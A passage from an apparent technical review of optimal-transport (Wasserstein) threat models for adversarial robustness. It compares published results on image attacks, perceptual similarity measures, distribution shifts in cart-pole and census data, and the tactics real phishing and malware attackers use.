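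Moving brightness between two neighbouring pixels raises the loss roughly in proportion to the difference between their gradients, so an adversary with a small budget does best to make sparse changes, at the pairs where this difference is largest. In an average CIFAR-10 photograph, a radius of 0.005 allows it to empty about 15 of the 3,072 pixel values into their neighbours, whereas a camera movement changes nearly all of them.

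The strongest attacks also concentrate brightness in a few pixels. In a batch of 100 MNIST digits at a radius of 0.5, exact PGD without a limit on pixel values made one pixel four times as bright as white, and in one image 16% of the brightness was above the white level. The repair step removes this excess, but the most damaging altered images still resemble pictures with a few faulty pixels more than pictures taken from a slightly different angle.

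### Training on transport attacks

A defence might help with ordinary image changes even if the attacks it trains on look nothing like them. Hu and colleagues tested this with the models they had trained on their stronger attack. The table shows accuracy before and after a fixed change that no adversary chose.

| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, transport-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, transport-trained |
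|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift, 5% | 97.8% | 91.2% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift, 10% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift, 20% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation, 5° | 98.5% | 91.0% | 91.6% | 82.8% |
| Rotation, 10° | 97.7% | 88.7% | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Rotation, 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, width 3 | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
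| Blur, width 5 | 93.1% | 75.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Blur, width 7 | 62.4% | 58.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

The one clear success was blur on CIFAR-10, where accuracy at width 3 rose from 35.1% to 69.5%. Transport training also helped with the largest CIFAR-10 rotation and, by one point, with the largest MNIST shift. The transport-trained model did worse in the other thirteen comparisons where the images were changed.

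Part of this is due to adversarial training lowering the CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy, which is ten points below the ordinary model's. A 10° rotation lowered its accuracy by a further 3.1 points, while the ordinary model's fell by 8.2. Transport training therefore made the model less sensitive to rotation on CIFAR-10, although the ordinary model was still more accurate at that angle. There was no such benefit on MNIST, where a 20° rotation lowered the transport-trained model's accuracy by 13.7 points and the ordinary model's by 7.0.

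Even the blur result is hard to credit to transport. Hu and colleagues did not test a model trained on l_p attacks on the same changes, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that adversarial training with an l_2 cost also helped under severe noise, blur and weather effects. The entropy term, which remains in the attack used in training, could be another cause because it spreads each pixel's brightness over its neighbours, much as blurring does. Neither explanation accounts for the poor results under blur on MNIST.

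One of the two reasons Hu and colleagues suggest for the disappointing results is that adversarial training does not yet protect against a large enough radius. A model that was correct on every image within a distance of 1 would also be correct on every shift within that distance, but their model is far from this, with 14% accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.02. They expect better defences to bring robustness to ordinary changes. This depends on a better defence being possible at such a radius, which is doubtful if some images within that radius differ in content from the original.

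Their other reason is that the threat model is too broad. They place perturbations on a spectrum from specific changes, such as shifts and rotations, to the Wasserstein ball. A developer can handle specific changes by adding shifted and rotated copies to the training data. The Wasserstein ball is harder to defend against, but the developer does not need to know which changes will occur. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which kept 93.6% accuracy under a 20% shift, probably had shifted copies in its training data. When the likely changes are known, adding such copies takes much less work than defending against the whole ball.

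### Requiring smooth movement

One way to narrow the threat model is to require that brightness move smoothly. In a shift, everything moves in the same direction by the same amount. Hu and colleagues propose limiting the variance of the movement, where Π_ij is the brightness that moves from position i to position j:

variance = sum of Π_ij × ‖j − i‖² − ‖ sum of Π_ij × (j − i) ‖²

The variance is the average squared length of a move minus the squared length of the average move. In the six-pixel row from the introduction, the one-pixel shift has a variance of 1 − 1 = 0. Greying by 0.4 moves 40% of the brightness by three pixels and leaves the rest in place, so its variance is 0.4 × 9 − 1.2² = 2.16. The limit therefore separates the two changes as intended.

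Limiting the variance of the moves works less well in other cases. An exact attack on CIFAR-10 needs to move only half a percent of the brightness by one pixel, which gives a variance of just 0.005. A rotation moves opposite sides of the image in opposite directions, so the average move is close to zero and subtracting it changes little. For a CIFAR-10 image with brightness throughout the frame, a plan that follows a 5° rotation has a variance of about 1.3, so a limit strict enough to exclude the attack would also exclude this plan.

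Hu and colleagues point out that the constraint is also not convex, so it does not fit into the existing projection methods. As a cruder alternative, they suggest filtering fine detail out of the gradient before each step, so that neighbouring pixels change in similar ways. They do not test either idea.

These attacks also restrict transport to a 5-by-5 window to keep computation manageable. The window's two-pixel limit lets an attack reproduce a 5% shift but neither of the larger shifts in the table. A 10° rotation also exceeds the limit, because it moves the corners of a CIFAR-10 image by almost four pixels. Training against such an attack cannot expose the model to the larger shifts, however large the radius.

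A smoothness rule for neighbouring pixels would suit rotations better than a limit on variance over the whole image. The Elastic attack in Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, has such a rule. The adversary gives each pixel an arrow, within a size limit, that points to the place from which the pixel takes its colour. The attack then blurs the arrows so that neighbours point in similar directions. Elastic is not a transport attack, because copying colours can change the total brightness, but it produces the kind of distortion that Wong and colleagues had in mind.

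### Human judgements of similarity

There is good support for the complaint that motivated pixel-level transport, which is that l_p norms are a poor measure of how much an image seems to change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people barely notice a slight rotation or shift, even when it produces a large l_p distance, while removing a few important edges can change what they see even when the l_p distance is small. For *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected human ratings of adversarial images and reported that l_p norms do not correlate with the ratings. They then tested fifteen other measures of image fidelity as possible replacements.

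This does not make transport cost the right replacement. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is a strong alternative. It feeds two images through a neural network, rescales the activations at each layer, and takes the l_2 distance between the results. Shifting a photograph slightly can change its pixels a great deal but leave the activations similar.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) checked LPIPS against human perception. Online participants saw an original photograph and an altered version in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. They then answered whether the two images were the same. The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each and collected 14,000 answers about 2,800 pairs. As a check, participants also saw pairs of identical images and called only 4.1% of them different.

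The share of "different" answers correlated at 0.94 with LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet. Even with random network weights, LPIPS correlated more strongly with the answers than l_2 distance did. The 0.94 correlation uses averages for each attack and strength, so it is weaker evidence about individual images. Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with l_2 and with SSIM, an older measure of structural similarity, but not with a transport distance. Hu and colleagues call transport more "perceptually-aligned" based on work from 1989 and ran no human study of their own.

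Laidlaw and colleagues also trained models on attacks limited by LPIPS distance. The table shows results on CIFAR-10. The last column counts only images that a model classified correctly under all four attacks tested: l_infinity, l_2, spatial (which warps the image) and recolouring.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | l_infinity attack | l_2 attack | Spatial attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
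| l_infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| l_2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 0.0% |
| LPIPS, with AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 27.8% |

The LPIPS-trained model resisted the spatial attack better than the model trained on that attack, even though its own training did not include it. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, the best LPIPS-trained model had 51.3% accuracy under the spatial attack, compared with 22.8% after l_2 training and 4.6% after l_infinity training. Transport training was supposed to produce this transfer from a general threat model to spatial changes. However, LPIPS training greatly reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and an attack limited by LPIPS distance still reduced the accuracy of the most robust models to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet subset.

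LPIPS can be fooled because it relies on a learned network. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes an optimiser that pulls an image towards a quite different one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. Changes that people hardly see can also produce a large LPIPS distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) compares how metrics and people rank two images by similarity to a third, and finds that imperceptible changes often reverse a metric's ranking but not people's. A transport distance has no learned network to exploit, but it can assign the same distance to a harmless shift and a redrawn digit.

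### Attacks that a developer did not foresee

Human ratings help show what people notice, but a developer also wants to know which training protects against new kinds of change. In the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models, each on a single attack, and tested them on others. They scored each model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack, so a score of 100 means the model matched that best accuracy.

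Raising the l_infinity training radius from 8 to 32 brightness steps increased the score against l_infinity attacks from 82.6 to 88.1, but the average score against six other attacks, including warping, fog and snow, fell from 42.2 to 31.8. Training with a larger radius can therefore make a model more specialised to the type of attack it was trained on. This result is a reason to doubt Hu and colleagues' hope that a larger Wasserstein radius will bring robustness to ordinary image changes, at least until the radius is large enough to include those changes.

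Kaufmann and colleagues expanded the benchmark to nineteen attacks on ImageNet models and chose eight for the main score. None of the nineteen is a Wasserstein attack. The Elastic attack is the closest to the shifts and distortions discussed here. The table gives accuracies for some of their models, with a radius of 4/255 for the l_infinity attack.

| Model | Clean | l_infinity attack | Average of eight attacks | Elastic |
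|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, l_infinity training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-50, l_2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 17.9% |
| ViT-base, l_infinity training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 26.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge, no adversarial training | 86.3% | 0.0% | 17.7% | 42.5% |
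| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 42.6% |

Adversarial training with an l_p norm raised a ResNet-50's accuracy against warping by only about seven points and lowered its clean accuracy by at least 20. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, raised accuracy against warping by 13.5 points and also improved clean accuracy. The two large models without adversarial training did best against Elastic, although one of them had zero accuracy under the l_infinity attack. Their size and training data differ from those of the other models, so the table does not isolate a cause. Still, to be worthwhile, a transport-trained model would have to beat data augmentation and larger models on warped images.

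## Shifts between datasets and the choice of transport cost

Dataset-level transport describes a shift between training and use well if the inputs move but keep their labels, and if the transport cost is low for the likely moves. The clearest successes come from simulations that meet both conditions. In real census and traffic data, the relation between inputs and labels often changes too, and choosing a different cost for moving inputs does little to account for that change.

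### Balancing a pole under changed physics

Sinha and colleagues tested their method on the cart-pole task, in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The program learned by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. Each state combined one of 30 ranges for the pole's angle with one of 15 ranges for its angular speed. The reward was highest when the pole was vertical and decreased as the pole tilted.

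The adversary altered single steps of the simulation. When the physics would have taken the pole to a state ŝ, the adversary replaced it with the state s that minimised

reward at s + γ × c(s, ŝ)

In effect, it tilted the pole a little further than the physics would have, and the penalty parameter γ kept the extra tilt small. Sinha and colleagues then compared this program with one trained without an adversary. They changed the pole's mass and length by a factor of two and gravity by a factor of five. The table gives the number of steps before the pole fell or the cart strayed too far, averaged across 1,000 trials of at most 400 steps each.

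| Physics | Ordinary training | Training with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

With a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity, both programs reached the maximum.

The adversary did not change the mass, the length or gravity during training. But all three changes in the table make the pole less stable, so after each step it tends to be slightly further from vertical than it would be with the original values. The adversary had produced the same kind of deviation during training, at a low transport cost. The cost therefore suits this shift well, although the test does not show that transport was necessary. Sinha and colleagues compared WRM only with ordinary training, because they saw no well-defined equivalent of a fixed radius for the other adversarial methods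 in this task.

In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, the adversary changes the simulated physics by altering the pole's mass and half-length. Each training example is a pair of these values, drawn uniformly from 0.05 to 0.20 kilograms and 0.25 to 0.75 metres. The program learns from a mixture of original and altered simulations. The harder tests lie outside the training range, and one changes gravity, which the adversary could not alter. The table shows average episode lengths at γ = 1, with a maximum of 1,000 steps.

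| Training method | Original | Heavy | Short | Strong gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 186.4 | 178.6 | 155.6 | 157.6 |
| Per-example budget | 345.0 | 286.3 | 240.0 | 243.7 |
| Separate ascent, as in WRM | 342.4 | 278.8 | 236.4 | 238.4 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 570.3 | 426.3 | 342.3 | 339.8 |
| Input-convex map | 829.3 | 725.2 | 561.7 | 472.5 |

The program trained with the input-convex map, a single cyclically monotone map learned for all examples, did best in every test. It also did far better under the original physics, where the ordinary program lasted only 186 steps, so much of its advantage is better control in general. Relative to their own results under the original physics, the input-convex program lost 13% to 43% of its steps in the three harder tests, while the ordinary program lost 4% to 17%. The results of Sinha and colleagues are cleaner evidence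 of robustness to a shift, since both of their programs had mastered the original task.

The penalised adversary in the third row also did no better than one with a fixed radius for each example. How well the adversary searched seems to have mattered more here than whether it had a budget or a penalty. Strengthening the adversary by lowering γ did not reliably help either. With a heavy pole, the agent trained with multi-start ascent lasted 426 steps at γ = 1, 489 at γ = 0.5 and 391 at γ = 0.1.

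### Setting a price for each feature

The cart-pole adversary needs a way to compare a change in kilograms with a change in metres. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues divide each change by the width of its training range:

cost = (change in mass / 0.15)² + (change in length / 0.50)²

Crossing the full range of either feature then costs 1. Without this correction, crossing the range of masses would cost the adversary 0.0225, and crossing the range of lengths would cost 0.25, about eleven times as much. Recording mass in grams would multiply the cost of the same change in mass by a million. With plain squared distance, the developer's choice of units therefore determines the relative costs of changing each feature.

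The weights on the features in the transport cost determine which shift raises the loss most. Suppose a tumour detector uses two features of a scan, the shape of a lesion and the brightness of the image. Its loss rises by 4 for each unit of change in shape and by 3 for each unit of change in brightness. An adversary shifts all scans by a in shape and b in brightness, at a transport cost of w₁a² + w₂b², which can be at most 1. The loss rises most when a is proportional to 4/w₁ and b to 3/w₂, and the increase is then √(16/w₁ + 9/w₂).

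| Price of shape, w₁ | Price of brightness, w₂ | Worst change in shape | Worst change in brightness | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 5.00 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 4.12 |

With equal prices, the adversary mostly changes the shape. Raising the price of shape to 16 makes it change almost nothing but brightness.

The weights in the transport cost can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A's loss rises by 4 per unit of shape and 1 per unit of brightness, and model B's by 1 and 3. With equal weights, the adversary can raise A's loss by 4.1 and B's by 3.2, so B looks more robust. With a weight of 16 on shape, it can raise A's loss by only 1.4 and B's by 3.0. If new scanners change the brightness but lesions keep their shape, equal weights would lead the developer to choose B, although A's loss would rise less.

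One way to set the prices is to look at how existing datasets differ. If average brightness typically differs by 1 unit between hospitals and the shape feature by 0.25 units, dividing each change by its typical size gives prices of 1 and 1/0.25² = 16. A fuller version replaces the separate prices with a matrix M:

cost = (x − x₀)ᵀ M (x − x₀)

The matrix M can also assign transport costs to combinations of changes. If new scanners tend to raise brightness and contrast together, M can give the joint change a low cost and a change in only one of them a high cost. A developer can learn M from pairs of examples by finding a matrix that places similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart.

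Another approach assigns a higher transport cost to changing features whose relation to the label is more stable. Brightness might correlate with tumours in one hospital because its sickest patients are scanned on an older machine, but not elsewhere. If changing brightness has a low transport cost, the adversary can break that correlation during training, which pushes the model to rely on shape. But the developer needs data from at least two hospitals to see that the correlation changes, and a third hospital may differ from both in some other way.

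Giving a feature a low weight in the transport cost also makes WRM's guarantee harder to obtain. The penalty on changing a feature with weight w has curvature 2γw, so the feature with the lowest weight can determine how large γ must be. If the loss curves as steeply in that feature's direction as in any other, halving its weight doubles the γ required for the guarantee.

### Measuring cost in a network's feature space

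Separate prices make little sense for the pixels of a photograph, because the meaning of a pixel depends on the pixels around it. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, instead measure cost in the last hidden layer of the network they are training. If g(x) is the list of activations in that layer for image x, then

c((x, y), (x₀, y₀)) = ½ ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖² if y = y₀, and infinity otherwise

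Two photographs can differ in almost every pixel and still be close under this transport cost. Volpi and colleagues hope that it assigns small values to realistic shifts, such as adding colour to a grey image, while keeping the content fixed. They cite earlier work suggesting that distances in the feature space of large networks tend to reflect differences in meaning.

The method alternates between training the network and altering images. In each round, it takes 15 gradient steps to increase an image's loss minus the transport penalty, then adds the altered copy to the training set with its original label. The next round can start from that copy and measure the transport cost from it. An image can therefore move far from the original over several rounds, even if each move is short.

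Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other datasets. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, MNIST-M puts MNIST digits on colour backgrounds, SYN contains computer-generated digits, and USPS contains digits from handwritten postcodes. The table gives accuracies at γ = 1.

| Test set | Ordinary training | One round | Two rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
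| SVHN | 28.3% | 28.4% | 30.6% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 55.7% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 77.8% | 77.2% | 76.8% |

Four rounds improved accuracy by 3.5 to 5.2 points on the three collections that look least like MNIST, but lowered it by 2.1 points on USPS. Volpi and colleagues attribute the drop to USPS being very similar to MNIST, while their method prepares the network for images that differ more from MNIST. They also compared it with ADDA, which adapts a network using unlabelled images from the new collection. ADDA did clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but worse on SYN, even though it had used images from SYN.

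It is less clear that the transport cost produced the gains. When Volpi and colleagues varied γ from 0.000001 to 10,000, accuracy on SVHN after four rounds stayed between 30.4% and 34.6%, with no clear trend. If the penalty were controlling how far the images moved, a ten-billion-fold change in γ should have had a larger effect. The number of gradient steps and rounds may have limited the movement instead. The feature-space cost did better than a pixel-space cost on unseen datasets, but Volpi and colleagues compared the two directly only for a single round at γ = 10,000.

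Their theory offers another explanation for the gains. When γ is high enough and every point in feature space corresponds to some image, the surrogate loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to

(1/γ) × ‖θ_y − sum over j of p_j θ_j‖²

Here θ_j is the last layer's weight vector for class j, p_j is the probability the model gives that class, and y is the correct class. Suppose only two classes matter and their weight vectors are 5 apart. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 90%, the squared distance is (0.1 × 5)² = 0.25. If it gives 50%, the squared distance is 6.25. So the method works much like a penalty on uncertain answers and on large differences between weight vectors. Such a penalty could help on many new datasets without describing colour, weather or any other particular shift.

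Volpi and colleagues also tested the method on computer-generated street scenes, where a network labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. They trained each network on scenes from one place in one season or type of weather, then tested it in two other places under five conditions each. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area, averaged over the classes. For networks trained on highway scenes, the method improved the score in all 50 tests. The largest gains came from training on the highway at night, where the average rose from 13.1 to 21.8. But for a network trained on a New York-like city in spring, the score fell in nine of ten tests, and the average dropped from 20.2 to 17.9.

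The cost also changes during training, because it depends on the network's current features. A network trained only on white digits on black is unlikely to develop features that separate colour from content. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021) keeps the feature-space distance but adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to loosen the constraint and allow larger shifts. Another option is to use frozen features from a larger network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet turned each CIFAR-10 image into 512 numbers, and the adversary changed those numbers. They tested the resulting classifiers only against attacks on the same features, so the experiment does not show whether a frozen feature space describes natural shifts.

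On CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, ordinary training beat all the robust methods tested with a pixel-space l_2 cost. This is direct evidence against that cost for one kind of natural shift. The feature-space cost has better results, but they come from digit collections and rendered street scenes.

### When the labels change and the inputs do not

All of these costs let inputs move but keep labels fixed. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how often real shifts are of this kind. Its benchmark, WhyShift, uses five tables of US census and traffic data. The tasks include predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 and whether a taxi ride lasts longer than half an hour. Most of the shifts are between places, such as from California to Puerto Rico, and a few are between years.

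Liu and colleagues split each drop in accuracy into a part that comes from a different mix of inputs, as when the new place has more old people, and a part that comes from a changed relation between inputs and labels, as when people with the same recorded characteristics earn less. To separate the two, the method focuses on inputs that are common in both places. If a model makes more errors on these inputs with the new place's labels than with the old ones, the relation has changed.

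| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy, points | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severity of accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
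| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift themselves, by changing the mix of ages, because they found so few natural examples in which the inputs dominated. They chose the rows to show a range of shifts, but the wider results are similar. Among 169 pairs of places or years with a drop of more than 8 points, a changed relation accounted for more than half of the drop in 87% of cases. (The paper also gives 169 as the number of all possible pairs in these tasks, so it is unclear how many pairs had smaller drops.)

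A transport cost that forbids label changes cannot describe most of this shift. Suppose 60 of 100 Californians with identical census records earn more than $50,000, but only 30 of 100 people with the same record do in Puerto Rico. Matching Puerto Rico would require changing 30 labels, each at infinite cost. Moving the inputs does not help, because 60 of the 100 examples would still have the label "more than $50,000".

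If the overall share of each label stays the same, the adversary can imitate a changed relation between inputs and labels by moving inputs. Suppose half of a dataset are graduates, 80% of whom earn more than $50,000, and the other half are non-graduates, 20% of whom do. In the new place, the figures are 60% and 40%. The adversary can match these figures by turning some high-earning graduates into high-earning non-graduates and the same number of low-earning non-graduates into low-earning graduates. This moves 20% of the dataset. If the two groups are a distance of 2 apart, the squared-distance cost is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, even though the share of graduates has not changed. A budget of 0.8 would also let the adversary move every example by about 0.9, almost half the distance between the groups. A developer who guards against the changed relation with this budget therefore also has to guard against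 many shifts that never happen.

A finite penalty for changing a label would allow the adversary to change labels, but the changes would not necessarily be realistic. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 95%, reversing that label raises the cross-entropy by 2.9. At 60%, reversing it raises the loss by only 0.4. With a penalty of 1 per reversed label, the adversary would reverse only the first, so it would attack the labels that the model predicts most confidently. In the move from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues found the largest changes among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. A developer would have to know this in advance to set a lower penalty for those people's labels.

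This objection is weaker for photographs. Liu and colleagues point out that people label a photograph from what it shows, so the same picture usually keeps the same label everywhere. A table often lacks information that affects the label, such as living costs or a patient's diet. Forbidding label changes is therefore more reasonable for the digit images that Volpi and colleagues used than for census data.

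### How robust methods did on real shifts

WhyShift compares 22 methods, including several that train for the worst case over a set of distributions by giving more weight to examples or groups with high losses. None of the 22 uses a Wasserstein distance, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about transport. It does show how much a worst-case method depends on choosing the right set of shifts.

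These methods were competitive in three of the seven settings above (moving house, taxi rides and the constructed age shift) and did worse in the others. Their accuracy also varied greatly with their hyperparameters. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the methods prepare for a predefined set of shifts without any information about the place where the model will be used. When they chose the hyperparameters using a small labelled sample from Puerto Rico, the worst-case methods improved notably. A developer could choose γ or the feature weights of a transport cost in the same way, but would need data from the new place.

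Methods that combine many decision trees had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy in the new location in six of the seven settings. They lost about as much accuracy there as other methods did, so their advantage probably came from fitting the original data better. In the revised version of their paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu and colleagues criticise research on robust algorithms for relying on structural assumptions that haven't been validated empirically.

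The most effective remedy they report was to add a feature to the data. They noticed that the jobs with the largest changes in Puerto Rico tend to require communication and that most people there speak Spanish, but the original table did not record how well people spoke English. Adding this feature from the census reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 to 2.1 points for one tree-based model, and it helped all 22 methods. No transport cost on the original table could have done the same, because a transport cost can only weight changes in features that the table contains.

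Liu and colleagues also added 250 examples from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data. Accuracy improved more when they drew the examples from the group with the largest changes than when they drew them at random. But both remedies depend on knowing where the model will be used. Adding the English feature brought no significant improvement for a model trained on Californian data and applied in South Dakota.

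## What attackers do and what it costs them

A transport budget represents an attacker who starts from an example in the defender's data, stays within a distance limit and usually follows the model's gradients. The attackers that companies encounter mostly build inputs from scratch, make changes that anyone can see, and stop when the effort costs more than it earns. Pixel distances describe such limits badly, but a transport cost can also be a sum of money, which makes the idea more useful for fraud than for images.

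### Evidence from companies and platforms

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports the phishing study that NIST summarised in 2025. The researchers examined a commercial detector's logs for July 2022, restricted to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. Two of them checked by eye about half of the 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 possible adversarial examples. The table lists the tactics used in those examples.

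| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Obscured login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used several tactics. Blurring and stretching, which account for 34 of the 147, move existing brightness over short distances, so pixel-level transport describes them fairly well. If a logo holds 1% of a page's brightness and stretching moves that brightness by ten pixels on average, the transport cost is only 0.1. Most of the other tactics add or remove content. A threat model that fixes the total brightness either forbids such changes or treats them as brightness moved a long way across the page.

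The sample is biased towards visible changes. If invisible noise made the detector confident about a page, that page would not have been among the uncertain cases, and a person looking at screenshots could have missed such noise in the pages that were. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out gradient-based methods, but argue that attackers have little reason to use them while easier tricks work.

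Images that advertise illegal services show a similar pattern. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied sexual images that criminals had altered to get past content filters, using changes such as noise, different colours, transparent boxes and unusual shapes. They distinguish these images from adversarial examples with nearly invisible noise and from images too corrupted to mean anything. The attacker can damage the picture a lot, as long as customers can still understand the advertisement.

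Incident records contain few attacks of the kind that researchers simulate. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. Successful evasion may go unnoticed, so these counts don't show how common it is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It finds that some of these attacks would not achieve a real attacker's goal, some would largely fail against ordinary security measures, and some were demonstrations by academics with no malicious purpose.

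Recent papers still describe the evidence this way. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), citing earlier work by Apruzzese and others, reports no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade a system that detects intruders in network traffic. It considers the most practical attack to be simple changes made without knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) allows for attackers who try random changes and keep the best one. Both papers rely on earlier arguments on this point, so they add little evidence about what attackers did in 2025 and 2026.

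### Choosing the starting input

Attackers who can supply any input don't start from an original, so there is no perturbation to measure. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of spammers who compose an image from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter. One could measure the distance from that image to the nearest training image, but spammers have no reason to keep it small.

Even an attacker who starts from ordinary data may not need to change it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs, at zero transport cost, and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, which makes this attack easier. The transport-trained CIFAR-10 model of Hu and colleagues misclassified 15.6% of unaltered images, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary model. An attacker submitting random test images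 would need about 6 attempts on average to find an error in the first model and about 19 in the second.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product whose attackers would need undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, but if it failed, they could use a more obvious one or a different starting input.

### Visible changes

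Research on adversarial examples often cites a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either attack works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

They also tested visible changes on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which had resisted many attacks within its l_infinity ball. Changing only the background around each digit reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It used no information about the model's weights or training data, and it needed a median of six queries to find an error.

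Neither kind of transport handles the line well. Suppose the line is white, one pixel wide and 28 pixels long, on a black background. It adds 28 units of brightness to a digit that has about 100. The corrected pixel-level threat model of Hu and colleagues excludes this change at any radius, because total brightness must stay the same. The original version compares rescaled images, so adding the line would be equivalent to moving about a fifth of the brightness from the digit to the line. In dataset-level transport with a squared l_2 cost, adding the line has a transport cost of 28. At the γ of 0.37 that Sinha and colleagues used, the penalty is about 10 units of loss, more than four times the loss of random guessing, so their adversary would not normally draw such a line during training.

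A developer could choose a transport cost to suit the attack, such as one that confines changes to a sticker-sized patch, but this cost only restates a list of permitted changes. The developer must already know about sticker attacks, and transport theory does not help discover them.

### Programs that must keep working

A malware detector usually extracts features from a program, such as the permissions an app requests, and classifies the resulting list of numbers. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the programs the problem space and the lists of numbers the feature space. An attacker can set the pixel values of a photograph directly, but one who has calculated an ideal list of features for software still needs a working program that produces it, and such a program may not exist.

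They identify four kinds of constraint on a real attack:

- available transformations: the changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it
- preserved semantics: the program must still do its harmful work
- plausibility: the program must look genuine to a person who inspects it
- robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive automatic cleaning, such as the removal of unused code

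Meeting these constraints also changes features the attacker did not intend to change. Code copied from another app may need other components to work, and each can appear in the feature list. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. The same code can have different side effects in different programs, so a developer cannot give it one fixed distance in feature space.

Suppose a malware detector records each feature as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Adding code with one useful feature and 24 side effects changes 25 entries, an l_2 distance of 5. Removing a permission changes one entry, a distance of 1. An l_2 ball of radius 2 therefore includes the permission removal, which may stop the malware from working, but excludes the code addition, which an automatic tool could make.

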